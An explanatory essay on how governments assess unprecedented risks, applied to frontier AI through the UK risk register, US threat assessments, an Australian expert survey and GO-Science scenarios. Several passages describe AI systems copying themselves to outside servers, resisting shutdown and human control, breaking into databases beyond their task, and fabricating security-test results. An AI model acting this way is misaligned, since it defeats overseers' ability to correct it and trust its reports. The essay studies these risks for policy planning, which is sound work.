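# Threat assessment for risks without precedent, and what governments know about frontier AI

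## How threat assessment works and what it lacks when nothing comparable has happened

A threat assessment is a government's written judgement of who or what could cause serious harm, how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. Intelligence agencies write most of them, and ministers, officials, military commanders and police forces use them to decide where to direct money and attention. Much of the work relies on past cases. An analyst estimating the chance of a flood on a particular river, or of a bombing by a group that has planted bombs before, can start from a base rate (how often the event has happened in comparable cases) and adjust from there.

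A risk without precedent is a possible harm for which no past case is close enough to give a usable frequency. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, raises several such risks. Companies, universities and independent developers build these models, so governments mostly have to assess them from outside. One method is a capability evaluation, which tests what a model can do, such as find software flaws or help with weapons biology. Open-weight models are easier to obtain than others because anyone can download and run their parameters, the numbers that training produces.

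### Capability and intent, likelihood and impact

The standard way to assess the threat from a hostile actor is to estimate its capability and intent. Greenhough's *The origin of threat assessment* traces this method to a 1958 paper on Cold War disarmament by J. David Singer, who wrote it as an equation: threat perception = estimated capability × estimated intent. Because the factors are multiplied, the result is zero if either one is zero, so a friendly neighbour with a large arsenal counts as no threat. Greenhough's example is the end of the Cold War, when the threat Singer had in mind disappeared because the Soviet Union fell and its hostile intent ended, even though nobody had removed the capability.

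Analysts have to estimate both capability and intent, and they usually trust their estimates of capability more. Capability often takes years to build and tends to leave physical traces, such as factories and test flights. Intent can change quickly, and analysts have to infer it from speeches, intercepted messages, doctrine and informants. The CIA's *Notes in National Intelligence* describes how American civilian intelligence adopted the armed forces' habit of starting from capabilities. It defines a capability as a course of action, or a faculty for development, that lies within an actor's capacity.

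British counter-terrorism analysts use this method daily. The Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre, based at the headquarters of the domestic security service MI5, sets the national threat level. MI5's *Introduction to Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre (JTAC)* says the centre also writes warnings and longer studies for "customers" across government. MI5's *Threat Levels* says each level is based on the available intelligence, the terrorists' capability, their intentions, and the timescale on which they might act. Analysts draw on past cases for all of these. They compare the current picture with previous attacks and events abroad, and use past incidents to work out likely methods and how long plots take to prepare.

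Floods and earthquakes have no intentions, so assessors rate hazards by likelihood and impact. The UK's national risk register places its entries the same way. Likelihood here usually means a frequency from the historical record, with corrections.

### Threat times vulnerability times consequence

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) adopted a formula meant to cover both terrorism and hurricanes: Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence. In its 2009 grant guidance, DHS defined threat as the likelihood of an attack, vulnerability as the relative exposure to an attack, and consequence as the expected impact.

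Congress requested an outside review of this approach, which the National Research Council published as *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010). The reviewing committee examined six of the department's models and processes. It considered the three-part breakdown a sound way to organise information, and it rated the models for earthquakes, floods and hurricanes near the state of the art because they rested on extensive data and had been checked against real events. But it rejected multiplying the three parts together to calculate the risk of terrorism.

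Multiplying threat, vulnerability and consequence works only if changing one doesn't change the others. A storm's path doesn't depend on the strength of the levees, but terrorists look for weakly defended targets, so threat depends on vulnerability. Suppose a group attacks one of two identical sites each year, picking at random, and each attack has an 80% chance of succeeding and causing a loss of 100. Each site then has a risk of 0.5 × 0.8 × 100 = 40, for a total of 80. If guards at the first site cut its vulnerability to 20%, the formula gives 10 for that site and 40 for the other, so the total appears to fall to 50. But if the group sees the guards and attacks the second site every time, the risk there rises to 1 × 0.8 × 100 = 80, and the total hasn't changed.

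The National Research Council committee's second complaint bears more directly on risks without precedent. Analysts had little experience of major terrorist attacks and no database from which to estimate probabilities. DHS often responded by relying on consequences, which are easier to estimate, and giving threat a low weight, which was 0.10 or 0.20 in the grants programme. If risk is simply the product of threat (T), vulnerability (V) and consequences (C), such a weight shrinks every score by the same factor and doesn't change the ranking. The committee guessed that the department was weighting logarithms instead, so that log R = 0.2 log T + 0.8 log(VC), where R is risk. Under that rule, a target that terrorists are ten times as likely to attack scores only about 1.6 times as risky (10 to the power 0.2). The committee called giving threat a low weight an unacceptable way to handle uncertainty,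 and advised readers to place "only low confidence" in most of the department's risk analyses until it improved them.

The review recommended writing Risk = f(T,V,C), which allows for interaction between the terms, and trying methods that model an opponent's choices, such as game theory and red teams (experts whose job is to defeat a defence). It also recommended that DHS state its uncertainties openly and separate those that more research could reduce from "deep uncertainty", which near-term research would change little. The review is sixteen years old and does not cover the department's present methods, but its point about independence is a matter of logic and still holds.

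### The Annual Threat Assessment of March 2026

The best-known public threat assessment is the one that U.S. law requires the intelligence agencies to produce each year. In the March 2026 edition, the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) described the most direct and serious threats to the United States "primarily during the next year", using information up to 14 March. The National Intelligence Council, which coordinates analysis across the agencies, prepared it with them. Its stated readers are policymakers, the military, law enforcement, Congress and the public, and the Council offers policymakers more information in a classified setting.

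The document is 34 pages long. It starts with threats to the homeland (drugs, migration, terrorism, missiles and the Arctic). A short part on technology covers AI and quantum computing. The rest covers military, space and cyber threats and threats from weapons of mass destruction, and then discusses each region in turn.

The assessment covers both capability and intent. On Taiwan, the agencies judge that China's military is probably making uneven progress on the forces it would need (capability) and that Chinese leaders do not currently plan to invade in 2027 (intent). On Iran, they write that before the war of 2026 the country had space-launch vehicles it could have used to develop an intercontinental missile by 2035, "should Tehran decide to do so". The agencies also look beyond their one-year focus where there is something to count, projecting that the number of missiles threatening the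 homeland will grow from more than 3,000 to more than 16,000 by 2035.

AI gets about a page. The U.S. Intelligence Community calls it a defining technology of the century, notes that armed forces have already used it to influence targeting, and expects it could help design weapons, affect cyber operations and make uncrewed vehicles more autonomous. China is the most capable competitor and aims to displace the United States as leader by 2030. Two remarks concern control: humans must "maintain control of the machines", and military and intelligence uses need careful engineering to reduce the "risk of AI autonomy" before wide deployment.

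The page does not estimate how likely any harm from AI is, name any developer or model, or describe a sequence of events by which AI would injure anyone. The sections on cyber attack and weapons of mass destruction, where a reader would look for AI-aided attacks, do not mention AI, although the weapons section lists synthetic biology and genomic editing among technologies that could lead to new biological threats.

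Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, went further when she presented the assessment to the Senate on 18 March. In her statement, published by her office (ODNI, 2026), she said that AI would probably accelerate cyber threats. She cited a case from August 2025 in which attackers used an AI tool to extort government bodies, health services, emergency services and religious institutions. She also spoke of machines that may threaten "to autonomously violate the interests of the American people". The written page therefore left out some of what the agencies thought even that week, and the classified versions may contain much more. An omission from the page is weak evidence that the agencies were unaware of a risk, but the page does show what they were ready to present to the public as an assessed threat.

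Klippenstein (2026), in *Is the AI Apocalypse for Real?*, read the agencies as holding that AI simply magnifies existing threats, and agreed with them. Comments by Jay Clayton, who now holds Gabbard's post and leads the White House's Super Intelligence Force ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI), support this reading. According to Frudd (2026), in *Trump Admin, US Businesses ‘Need To Be Wary’ Of AI Espionage*, Clayton told an interviewer in October that AI "amplifies" cyber risks, and named China, Russia, Iran and North Korea as countries to stay ahead of. Amplification fits the standard method well because the actors and their intent are already known, so the analyst only has to raise the estimate of their capability. Gabbard's remark about machines acting autonomously does not fit, because it involves no familiar actor.

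### Different ways of having no precedent

Sometimes an event has never happened, but its mechanism is known. The March assessment discusses one such case, a quantum computer able to break current encryption. No country has built one, but specialists understand how it would break the encryption and which information it would expose. An assessor can split an event like this into steps and look for evidence on each, and some of the steps will have happened before.

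AI-aided attacks, such as a group using a model to help it make a pathogen or shut down a power grid, mostly belong in this category. People have attempted biological attacks and carried out cyber attacks without AI, and the extortion case of August 2025 was a small AI-aided attack, but a severe one has no precedent. It is unclear how much a model adds to what attackers could already do, though capability evaluations can partly answer this. Assessors can still consider capability and intent, because the attacker is human.

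Loss of control over AI means that a system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they cannot stop or correct it. The mechanism is only partly known. An assessor can describe the early steps with some confidence because they are no longer hypothetical. Frudd mentions a series of breaches by AI "swarms", groups of AI programs working together, which led some industry leaders to suggest slowing development. The later steps are mostly conjecture. Experts disagree about whether a system would keep going against a determined effort to shut it down, and about how a break-in that engineers can contain would grow into harm on a national scale.

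"Intent" fits this case badly because harm can occur without anyone wanting it. The developer wants a product and the user wants a task done, but the way the system carries out the task causes damage. If an assessor finds no intent and enters a zero, Singer's equation gives a threat of zero, however capable the system is. Estimating the system's own intent is not much better. Its tendencies come from training, and its developers do not specify them line by line. What it writes about its aims is weak evidence, because training shaped that text too. A new version may also replace it within months, so its track record may soon stop being useful.

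An assessor could treat loss of control as a hazard, like a storm, and leave out intent. This avoids the problem of having no hostile mind to study, but threat and vulnerability still can't be treated as independent. An AI system pursuing a task may respond to a safeguard by finding a way around it, much as a terrorist goes around a guarded site.

Assessors cannot list or score harms that no one has thought of. They can only keep looking, avoid presenting their list as complete, and favour preparations that would help in many different emergencies. Once somebody describes such a harm, it can go on the list, though the description usually lacks most of the mechanism.

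### What a record of zero events can support

When something has never happened, how unlikely assessors can judge it to be depends on how long people have been watching for it.

Suppose the event has the same chance p every year, and that one year's outcome does not affect the next. The chance of n quiet years in a row is (1 − p)^n. Now ask how large p could be before such a quiet run becomes surprising, taking "surprising" to mean a chance below 5%. Setting (1 − p)^n = 0.05 and solving gives the 95% upper bound:

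p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war for roughly 80 years. If each year is independent and carries the same risk, the 95% upper bound on the annual probability is 3.7%. ChatGPT, which brought large language models to a mass public, is about four years old, and four years without an event would give an upper bound of 53%.

| Years without an event | 95% upper bound on the yearly chance | Laplace's estimate, 1/(n + 2) |
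|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 33% |
| 4 | 53% | 17% |
| 10 | 26% | 8.3% |
| 80 | 3.7% | 1.2% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 0.3% |

The bound is an upper limit, not an estimate. Four years without an event are compatible with a yearly chance of 50%, and also with one in a billion. To get a single figure, the assessor has to add an assumption about which values were plausible before observation began. Laplace's rule, in the last column, assumes that every value of p between 0 and 1 was equally plausible. With 80 years of data, the result depends largely on the record, but with only four, most of the 17% comes from the assumption, and a different assumption would give a very different number.

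All of this assumes a constant rate. That assumption is doubtful for nuclear war, because arsenals and alliances have changed a great deal since 1945, and it is plainly wrong for AI. The models in the fourth year differ from those in the first, far more people use them, and developers give them more access to other computers. Defences also change, so the rate could in principle be falling.

Suppose instead that the chance doubles each year, from p to 2p, 4p and then 8p. By the same 5% standard, four years without an event would be unsurprising even if the first-year chance were as high as about 11%. The fourth-year chance would then be 87%, and doubling it again for the fifth year gives a figure above 100%. The record therefore sets no upper limit on the chance in the fifth year, which is the year the assessor cares about.

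The estimate also depends on when the count of years starts. Years in which no model could have given meaningful help with an attack provide no evidence about models that can. If the relevant capability arrived six months ago, n is 0.5 and the upper bound on the yearly chance is 99.75%.

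## Writing a scenario that can be assessed

Nobody can put a probability on "AI could cause a catastrophe", because the phrase leaves open what happens, whom it harms and by when. An assessor has to replace it with an event that either will or won't happen within a stated period. The United Kingdom publishes its method for doing this. Its government keeps an internal National Security Risk Assessment and releases an external version. The latest edition is the UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), dated 14 July. It contains 87 standalone risks and eight linked scenarios, according to the UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), a companion for new readers.

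### How a risk enters the register

The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, written for the 2023 edition, describes the early steps. Officials ask departments, the devolved administrations, government scientists, universities and companies which risks the country faces. They aim for a set that represents the range of emergencies the country might face, rather than a complete list. Each risk has an owner, usually a government department, which assesses its likelihood and impact.

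Officials and experts then write the risk up as a reasonable worst-case scenario, which is the worst plausible version after excluding highly unlikely variations. The river flooding scenario is a two-week flood in a large urban area that cuts off electricity and telecommunications for several weeks. The pandemic scenario is an unknown pathogen that makes half the population ill, although the government says the real share could be higher or lower.

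A likelihood estimate applies to a specific scenario, not to the hazard in general. The 2026 guide's 5–25% chance of a pandemic over five years is for one of roughly the severity it describes. The more severe the scenario, the less likely it is, so whoever writes it has to decide how severe it can be and still count as plausible. The historical record helps with floods, but a risk without precedent has no record of smaller events to extrapolate from, so the cut-off is a matter of judgement.

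Panels from industry, local bodies, charities and universities review the drafts alongside government specialists. For the 2023 edition, the Cabinet Office set up separate groups for themes such as cyber attack and for types of impact such as disruption to essential services. Reviewers add information, point out uncertainties and look for inconsistent scoring. The government says it mixes reviewers from different backgrounds to avoid groupthink.

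New entries often follow events. According to Defence Online (2026), the 2026 edition added seven risks, including interference in the democratic process and cyber attacks on water, police systems and data infrastructure. The water entry reflects reported attacks on the sector, and another new entry, "digital resilience failure", builds on the global IT outage of July 2024. Officials also revised the power-cut scenario after the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal. Learning from events is sensible, but it does little to help assess a risk that has not yet caused one.

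### The scales for likelihood, impact and confidence

Likelihood is the chance that the scenario happens at least once in the assessment period. The period is five years for accidents and natural hazards, and two years for malicious risks such as terrorism and cyber attack, because these change faster. For malicious risks, the Cabinet Office weighs the attacker's intent against its capability and the target's vulnerability, then expresses the result as a percentage so that it can be plotted on the same chart as the likelihood of a flood.

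The chart has five likelihood scores. The yearly figures below are conversions that assume a constant rate.

| Score | Chance in the period | Per year, if the period is five years | Per year, if the period is two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | under 0.2% | under 0.04% | under 0.1% |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 0.04–0.2% | 0.1–0.5% |
| 3 | 1–5% | 0.2–1.0% | 0.5–2.5% |
| 4 | 5–25% | 1.0–5.6% | 2.5–13.4% |
| 5 | over 25% | over 5.6% | over 13.4% |

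A terrorist attack can therefore be roughly two and a half times as likely in a given year as a flood with the same score. Anyone who adopts the scale also needs to use its time periods.

Assessors also score impact from 1 (minor) to 5 (catastrophic). They look at seven kinds of harm: to human welfare, essential services, the economy, public behaviour, security, the environment and the UK's international position. In the 2023 method, they scored each from 0 to 5 and combined the results into one number. The 2026 guide describes the overall score as driven by the most severe consequences across the seven.

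Each score also has a confidence rating, which depends on the quality of the evidence, the assumptions behind the analysis and outside factors that could change the result. On each risk's chart, lines extending from the dot show the uncertainty, and they can be long. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* reports that the government puts the likelihood of a digital outage between 1% and over 25%, with an impact from moderate to catastrophic. That range covers nine of the chart's 25 cells.

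### Where AI stands

The government separates acute risks from chronic ones. An acute risk is a discrete, time-bound event, such as a major fire, that needs an emergency response. A chronic risk weakens the economy, security or way of life over years. The guide's examples are climate change, antimicrobial resistance and "the evolving impact of artificial intelligence".

Only acute risks go through the scoring process. Chronic risks have their own document, the UK Government's *Chronic Risks Analysis* of 2025, which covers 26 of them, including the use and capability of AI. It describes ordinary probabilistic assessment as less effective for systemic, enduring problems. The Cabinet Office and the Government Office for Science instead gathered evidence, held workshops about possible futures and mapped which risks feed into one another. In one sample scenario, AI-designed ransomware makes cyber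 attacks more frequent and severe, while a shortage of skilled staff leaves many firms undefended. Readers then imagine how the situation might develop over 20 years and beyond. The exercise can help a company find weak points, but the sample scenario has no threshold of harm and no deadline, so nobody could later say whether it had come true.

Owners of acute risks must show how chronic risks, including AI, make their own risk worse, and the guide notes that AI can automate cyber attacks, speed them up and lower the skill they require. The guide thus treats AI as something that makes familiar threats worse, much as the American intelligence agencies did in March. No entry in its list of the most significant risks describes an emergency caused by an AI system itself.

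A member of Parliament asked in February 2026 whether the next register would include loss of control over AI. In a written answer, *Artificial Intelligence*, the Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis (2026) said that the government keeps all entries under review and treats AI as a chronic risk, but he did not say whether loss of control would be included. He added that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology has its own AI risk register, which covers national security, defence, the economy and society and includes loss-of-control scenarios. He gave no likelihood or impact for those scenarios.

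The chronic label suits gradual effects, such as a slow rise in misinformation, but it fits loss of control poorly. If a system that nobody could stop disrupted hospitals for a fortnight, that would be a discrete event needing an emergency response, which is how the government defines an acute risk. The register already makes this distinction for climate change, where the warming trend is listed as chronic and the floods it worsens are scored as acute risks.

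The chart can show uncertainty about a risk's likelihood, and the government was willing to publish a digital-outage estimate that runs from 1% to over 25%. This weakens the best reason for keeping loss of control off the chart, which is that nobody knows where to put it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) acknowledges that expert opinion on the likelihood of loss of control "varies greatly", and some researchers think it implausible.

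### An Australian attempt to score AI

In 2025 the Australian charity Good Ancestors applied the UK method to AI. It asked 64 experts in AI, public policy, cyber security, national security and law to assess five threats to Australia. The charity reported the main results in Good Ancestors' *Horizon 2* (2025), a submission to a government consultation on cyber security, which defines the threats as follows:

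- Unreliable agent actions: an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks on its own) pursues the intended goal incompetently. For example, it claims to have tested a system's security but has invented the results.
- Unauthorised agent actions: an agent competently pursues a goal that nobody intended. Asked to do market research, it breaks into confidential databases.
- Open-weight misuse: people remove the safeguards from a model they have downloaded and use it to cause harm.
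- Access to dangerous capabilities: a model gives people specialist help with, say, advanced hacking or biological weapons.
- Loss of control: a system escapes human control, for instance by copying itself or by improving itself in ways that people can't follow.

The experts estimated the likelihood that each threat would cause at least "moderate" harm in Australia within five years, which meant at least nine deaths or A$20 million in costs. They separately judged how severe the harm would be if it did occur. "Significant" harm started at 41 deaths or A$200 million, "severe" at 201 deaths or A$2 billion, and "catastrophic" above 1,000 deaths or A$20 billion. These labels don't match the British ones, since "moderate" is the second of five levels in the Australian study and the third in the UK. The experts also rated the government's existing measures.

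| Threat | Experts who put the chance of moderate or worse harm at 55% or more | Experts who expected significant or worse harm if it occurred | Experts who found current measures inadequate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable agent actions | 71% | 48% | 78% |
| Unauthorised agent actions | 47% | 43% | 80% |
| Open-weight misuse | 52% | 67% | 86% |
| Access to dangerous capabilities | 33% | 77% | 84% |
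| Loss of control | 18% | 74% | 93% |

The threats the experts thought most likely were generally not the ones they thought worst. Of the experts, 54% chose "catastrophic" for loss of control, compared with 42% for dangerous capabilities, 17% for open-weight misuse and 9% for unauthorised actions. The Strategist's *AI's national‑security risks are falling through the gaps* (2025) gives the likelihood of harm as 40–50% for dangerous capabilities and 10–20% for loss of control. The experts ranked dangerous capabilities as the top priority.

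The experts disagreed a good deal. Almost one in five put loss of control at 55% or higher, far above the 10–20% reported for the group. About a quarter thought that the harm, if it came, would stay below the "significant" level. Some of this disagreement may be about AI itself, and some may come from the question. Good Ancestors counts a system bypassing its containment as one route to loss of control, so one expert could have pictured a brief breakout and another a permanent escape. The threshold is also low enough that a software failure costing A$20 million and injuring nobody counts as moderate harm, which makes the 71% for unreliable agents less surprising.

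The Strategist article then compares these results with the UK's national assessment and concludes that loss of control is similar to a pandemic in likelihood and consequence. The figures don't establish that, because the UK likelihood score is based on the chance of the catastrophic version, while the 10–20% is the chance of moderate harm or worse. "Catastrophic" is how bad the typical expert thought the harm would be if it occurred. Suppose an expert gives a 15% chance of moderate or worse harm. If half of those cases would be catastrophic, the catastrophic version has a 7.5% chance and scores 4, like the pandemic. If only one in ten would be, the chance is 1.5% and the score is 3.

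The time periods also don't match. Harm from dangerous capabilities would mostly come from malicious use, and the UK assesses malicious risks over two years. If the risk is constant over time, a 40–50% chance over five years becomes about 18–24% over two, which lowers the score from 5 to 4. If the danger is growing as models improve, the chance in the first two years would be lower still.

The panel was also not a random sample. Its members came from universities, law firms and AI labs, according to the study's press release, Australians for AI Safety's *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (2025). People who agree to rate AI threats are probably more worried than their colleagues, and Good Ancestors was campaigning for an Australian AI Act when it published the results. Even a random sample of 64 would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points on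 a share near one half. The press release also presented the severity ratings for dangerous capabilities, which were conditional, as though the experts had forecast hundreds of deaths a year.

A larger survey gives some support to the general level of concern. Researchers from Queensland and MIT consulted 272 experts, according to the University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026). MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that the experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes on current trends. But these experts considered intangible harms such as loss of privacy alongside deaths and financial losses, so they used "catastrophic" differently from the Australian study. The two groups are also not fully independent, because a researcher from the MIT team's laboratory contributed to the Australian study.

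The Australian study is probably most useful for showing that people will answer such questions. It gave 64 specialists definitions and thresholds and got ratings that others can check and dispute, which is more than the chronic category produces.

### What a shared cell can hide

A risk matrix can mislead even when the scenario is well written and the estimate is sound. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed that a matrix can give a higher rating to the smaller of two risks. When the frequent risks are mild and the rare ones severe, it can even lead to worse decisions than choosing at random.

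The bands are so wide that risks in the same cell can have very different expected losses. Suppose two risks both score 3 for likelihood (1–5%) and would both cause 41–200 deaths, the Australian study's "significant" band. Risk A has a 1% chance of killing 41 people, so its expected loss is 0.01 × 41 = 0.41 deaths. Risk B has a chance just under 5% of killing 200, so its expected loss is almost 0.05 × 200 = 10 deaths, about 24 times as large. If both bands were exactly fivefold wide, the ratio could reach 5 × 5 = 25.

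Risk C has a 6% chance of killing 45 people. It scores 4 for likelihood and falls in the same impact band as B, so the chart ranks it higher. But its expected loss is only 2.7 deaths, a little over a quarter of B's.

The scale's top category has no upper limit. On the Australian scale, an event that kills 2,000 people and one that kills 200,000 are both catastrophic, and if they are equally likely they share a cell despite a hundredfold difference in expected deaths. The worst AI scenarios would all fall into that category. Even if loss of control did belong in the same cell as a pandemic, that would be little help in deciding which deserved more money.

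### Planning for the wrong pandemic

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's first report, published in July 2024, found that the UK had prepared for the wrong pandemic. The UK's plans centred on influenza, and the main strategy dated from 2011. The Inquiry criticised the reliance on a single reasonable worst-case scenario and recommended that the government assess a wider range of scenarios for each kind of risk.

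The 2017 edition of the register had one scenario for pandemic influenza, in which up to half the population fell ill and between 20,000 and 750,000 people died, and another for new infectious diseases, in which several thousand people fell ill and up to 100 died. Covid-19 was a new disease that spread on the scale of the influenza scenario, so neither entry described it. The influenza scenario also began with the disease already widespread, and the Inquiry found that planners had concentrated on coping with the consequences and given too little thought to preventing the spread.

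The 2026 edition no longer assumes that the next pandemic will be influenza, since its main scenario involves an unknown pathogen. But an AI entry could easily repeat the old mistake of assuming one kind of threat. If the only scenario were a hostile state using a model to attack the power grid, planners would prepare for a foreign enemy and might never ask who could order a domestic company to shut down its own system.

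### The case for planning around consequences

The government has a reasonable answer to some of this, since it does not present the register as a forecast. Because it "cannot perfectly predict how risks will unfold", it prepares for consequences that many risks share, with stockpiles and response teams useful in most emergencies. A hospital needs a working generator whether a storm or an AI-aided attack has cut the power. Misplacing a risk on the chart does little harm to this kind of preparation, and the right equipment may be in place even for an emergency that nobody foresaw.

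But the guide also recommends the chart for comparing threats accurately and setting priorities, and Cox's criticism applies fully to that use. Planning for common consequences also works less well when the right response depends on the cause. Covid-19 required testing and tracing on a larger scale than the influenza plans had provided for. If an AI system were out of control, emergency services could restore water and power in the usual way, but somebody would also have to find every running copy, cut off its access to other computers and stop people from restarting it. General stockpiles don't help with those tasks, so planners need separate scenarios for loss of control.

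An assessor could start with something like this, which is an illustration and not an official text:

> Before October 2031, an AI system copies itself to computers outside its developer's control and keeps running for at least 14 days after the developer starts trying to stop it. Its actions during that time cause at least 41 deaths in the UK.

The deadline lets someone check the answer later. The 14-day requirement excludes a breach that engineers contain within hours. Because the deaths are part of the event, a single probability covers both the escape and the harm, which avoids the difficulty with the Australian figures. The assessor can also look for evidence on each part separately. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists two conditions for loss of control: the system must be able to undermine human control, and it must tend to use that ability in harmful ways. Tests can provide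 some evidence on both.

One such scenario is not enough, given what happened with influenza. The assessor should write others that call for different responses, such as one with an open-weight model, where thousands of people hold copies and no company can switch them off. Each added detail, such as the system getting out through a stolen password or disrupting a cloud service used by hospitals, makes the event less likely but often makes the story more convincing. Planners need such details to run an exercise, but the assessor should assign the probability to the short version without them.

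## Scanning for early signs and choosing warning indicators

An assessor who has written a scenario with a deadline needs warning indicators, which are observable signs, chosen in advance, that the threat is getting closer. Indicators only cover threats that somebody has already described, so governments also use horizon scanning, a systematic search for early signs of developments that could matter later.

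### How a horizon scan works

The British definition of horizon scanning comes from a 2013 review by Sir Jon Day. The Government Office for Science's *A brief guide to futures thinking and foresight* describes it as a systematic examination of information to find threats, risks, emerging issues and opportunities "beyond the Parliamentary term". After the review, ultimate responsibility for scanning went to the Cabinet Secretary, the country's most senior civil servant, according to Civil Service Quarterly's *Horizon scanning* (2016).

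The question a team starts with limits what its scan can find. The Government Office for Science warns in *The Futures Toolkit* (2024) that a team studying the future of the car may miss wider changes in how people travel. Likewise, a team that asks only which AI models can write malicious software could miss attackers who combine several weaker tools.

The team then recruits up to ten scanners from different backgrounds and picks sources outside its normal reading, such as foreign newspapers, specialist journals, researchers' social media posts and interviews. It can save time by reading other organisations' scans, but these are always somewhat out of date. Each scanner writes about one page a week describing a development, how it relates to the question and why it might matter. Ten people produce about 60 pages in six weeks. At this stage, scanners should include ideas even if they seem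 irrelevant.

Next, the team holds a workshop to group the pages into themes and rate each theme from 1 to 5 for likelihood and impact. The final report covers perhaps four to eight drivers of change.

The workshop cuts 60 pages to a handful of themes and could easily leave out an unfamiliar risk. The toolkit's instruction to include unlikely, high-impact developments partly guards against this. Teams could also keep the discarded pages and reread them at the next scan, since a second or third report of something odd deserves more attention than the first.

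### Whether scanning changes decisions

The results of a scan have to reach someone with the power to act on them. The Government Office for Science (GO-Science) advises teams to plan how they will use a scan before starting it, and to involve decision-makers throughout instead of sending them a finished report.

It also concedes that proving the effect afterwards "will be hard", because the benefits are often bad ideas avoided and assumptions corrected. Officials may not change their plans even for a risk they have written down, as the UK's focus on influenza before Covid-19 showed. A department could record its intended decision and budget before a scan and compare them with what it did afterwards. This would take little effort and would show whether its plans had changed, though it wouldn't prove that the scan caused the change.

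The United States has tried putting senior decision-makers in charge. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) requires the Secretary of Defense to set up the committee by 1 April 2026. The Deputy Secretary of Defense and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff chair it, and its members include the second-in-command of each armed service and the Pentagon's chief financial officer. These people can move money and staff without waiting for someone else to accept their findings.

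The committee has to analyse which technologies could lead to artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks), what adversaries might do with advanced AI, and how to defend against it. It must meet at least every three months and report to Congress by 31 January 2027, with the unclassified part open to the public. The law behind the committee expires at the end of 2027, so the scanning may stop eleven months after the report is due.

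### Five futures for AI by 2030

Scanning produces a list of possible changes, and scenarios explore how they might combine. The Government Analysis Function says in *Horizon scanning and futures thinking tools for government analysts* that GO-Science often helps departments turn these lists into scenarios. In similar work, Canada's Privy Council Office co-hosted the workshop that Cass-Beggs and da Mota summarised in *AI National Security Scenarios*.

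Most forecasting models project past trends forward and assume the system will keep working the same way, so they become less reliable as the world changes. Scenario writers instead ask what would follow if the system itself changed, and they usually describe several futures without saying which is most likely.

The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five such futures and deliberately gives no likelihoods. The scenarios can overlap, and the real future could move from one to another, so nobody could give them probabilities that add up to 100%. A reasonable worst-case scenario, by contrast, needs a likelihood before it can go on the risk register.

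GO-Science released five AI scenarios in June 2026, updating a set from 2023. Global Government Forum reported on the update in July in *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026). For the 2023 set, GO-Science consulted more than 70 experts and chose five factors that were both important and highly uncertain. Taking two extreme outcomes for each factor gave 2⁵ = 32 combinations. The team removed the inconsistent combinations, which left 13, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative.

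GO-Science worked on the update with the science and technology department and the AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models for the government. They rewrote the evidence and scenarios, and made job losses a separate variable from adoption, for a total of six. Each variable runs from 1 to 5. The table compares the mildest scenario, Slow Burn, with the fifth, Take-Off.

| Variable | Meaning of 1 | Meaning of 5 | Slow Burn | Take-Off |
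|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Progress slows and AI struggles with long, open-ended tasks | AI outperforms experts at nearly all cognitive tasks | 1 | 5 |
| Distribution and access | A few companies and countries control the best models | Many compete, and open-weight models are about as good | 3 | 2 |
| Security | AI often evades control, and severe misuse is widespread | AI acts as intended, and misuse is rarer and milder | 4 | 1 |
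| Adoption | Regular use, but with tight limits on autonomy | AI runs through business and daily life with wide autonomy | 1 | 4 |
| Labour displacement | AI mostly helps workers | AI mostly replaces them | 1 | 5 |
| Global cooperation | Rivalry leads to fragmentation and conflict | Countries agree on shared standards | 3 | 1 |

In two of the other scenarios, Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, progress continues at about its present pace. The remaining one, Open Frontier, has the same slowdown as Slow Burn but far more misuse.

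In Take-Off, AI systems start automating AI research and by 2029 outperform experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. A partnership between the US government and leading companies controls the best systems. Britain and other close allies get limited access several months later, and the public several months after that. The leading system's operators don't know that it developed goals during training that include resisting human control. A leaked memo suggests that it tried to copy itself to an outside server, but officials are in an arms race with China and dismiss the concerns. The incidents look isolated, and the fixes appear to work.

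Take-Off is the only scenario with very fast progress and the only one in which a system secretly resists control, so the set doesn't include a case of fast progress with secure systems. GO-Science warns that systems operating outside human control could cause significant harm without dramatic gains in capability, but a reader of the scenarios might conclude that loss of control matters only if progress accelerates.

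GO-Science suggests three exercises for policy teams: choosing a future they want and working backwards to the steps that would lead there, testing a policy against all five scenarios, and introducing a shock to see what fails. The scenarios leave out any new action by the UK government so that teams can add their own policies.

The Department of Health and Social Care used only three scenarios: Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. It assumed AI would be advanced and asked how the health system would use and govern it. That kept the exercise manageable, but by leaving out both scenarios in which progress slows, the department in effect forecast that it would not. This also excluded Open Frontier, in which attackers generally outpace defenders, a scenario that a hospital's security team might have wanted to test.

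### Progress that does not come from scale

Much of AI's recent progress has come from training larger models with more data and computing power. A team that watched only these inputs could miss a change in method. *UK urged to broaden AI strategy beyond scaling race* (Horton, 2026) reports that in April 2026 the Alan Turing Institute's security research centre identified 15 other approaches that could shape future systems, including new model designs, training methods and hardware. The researchers expect gains to come mainly from combining approaches, and warn that heavy investment in current methods may temporarily hide the potential of newer ones.

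They still expect large-scale computing power to separate leading countries from the rest, so data-centre construction remains worth tracking. But an assessor also needs indicators of what models can do, regardless of how they were developed. The institute recommended a permanent group of specialists from several fields to assess AI for national security. Such a group could notice a new method before its effects were visible in anyone's spending.

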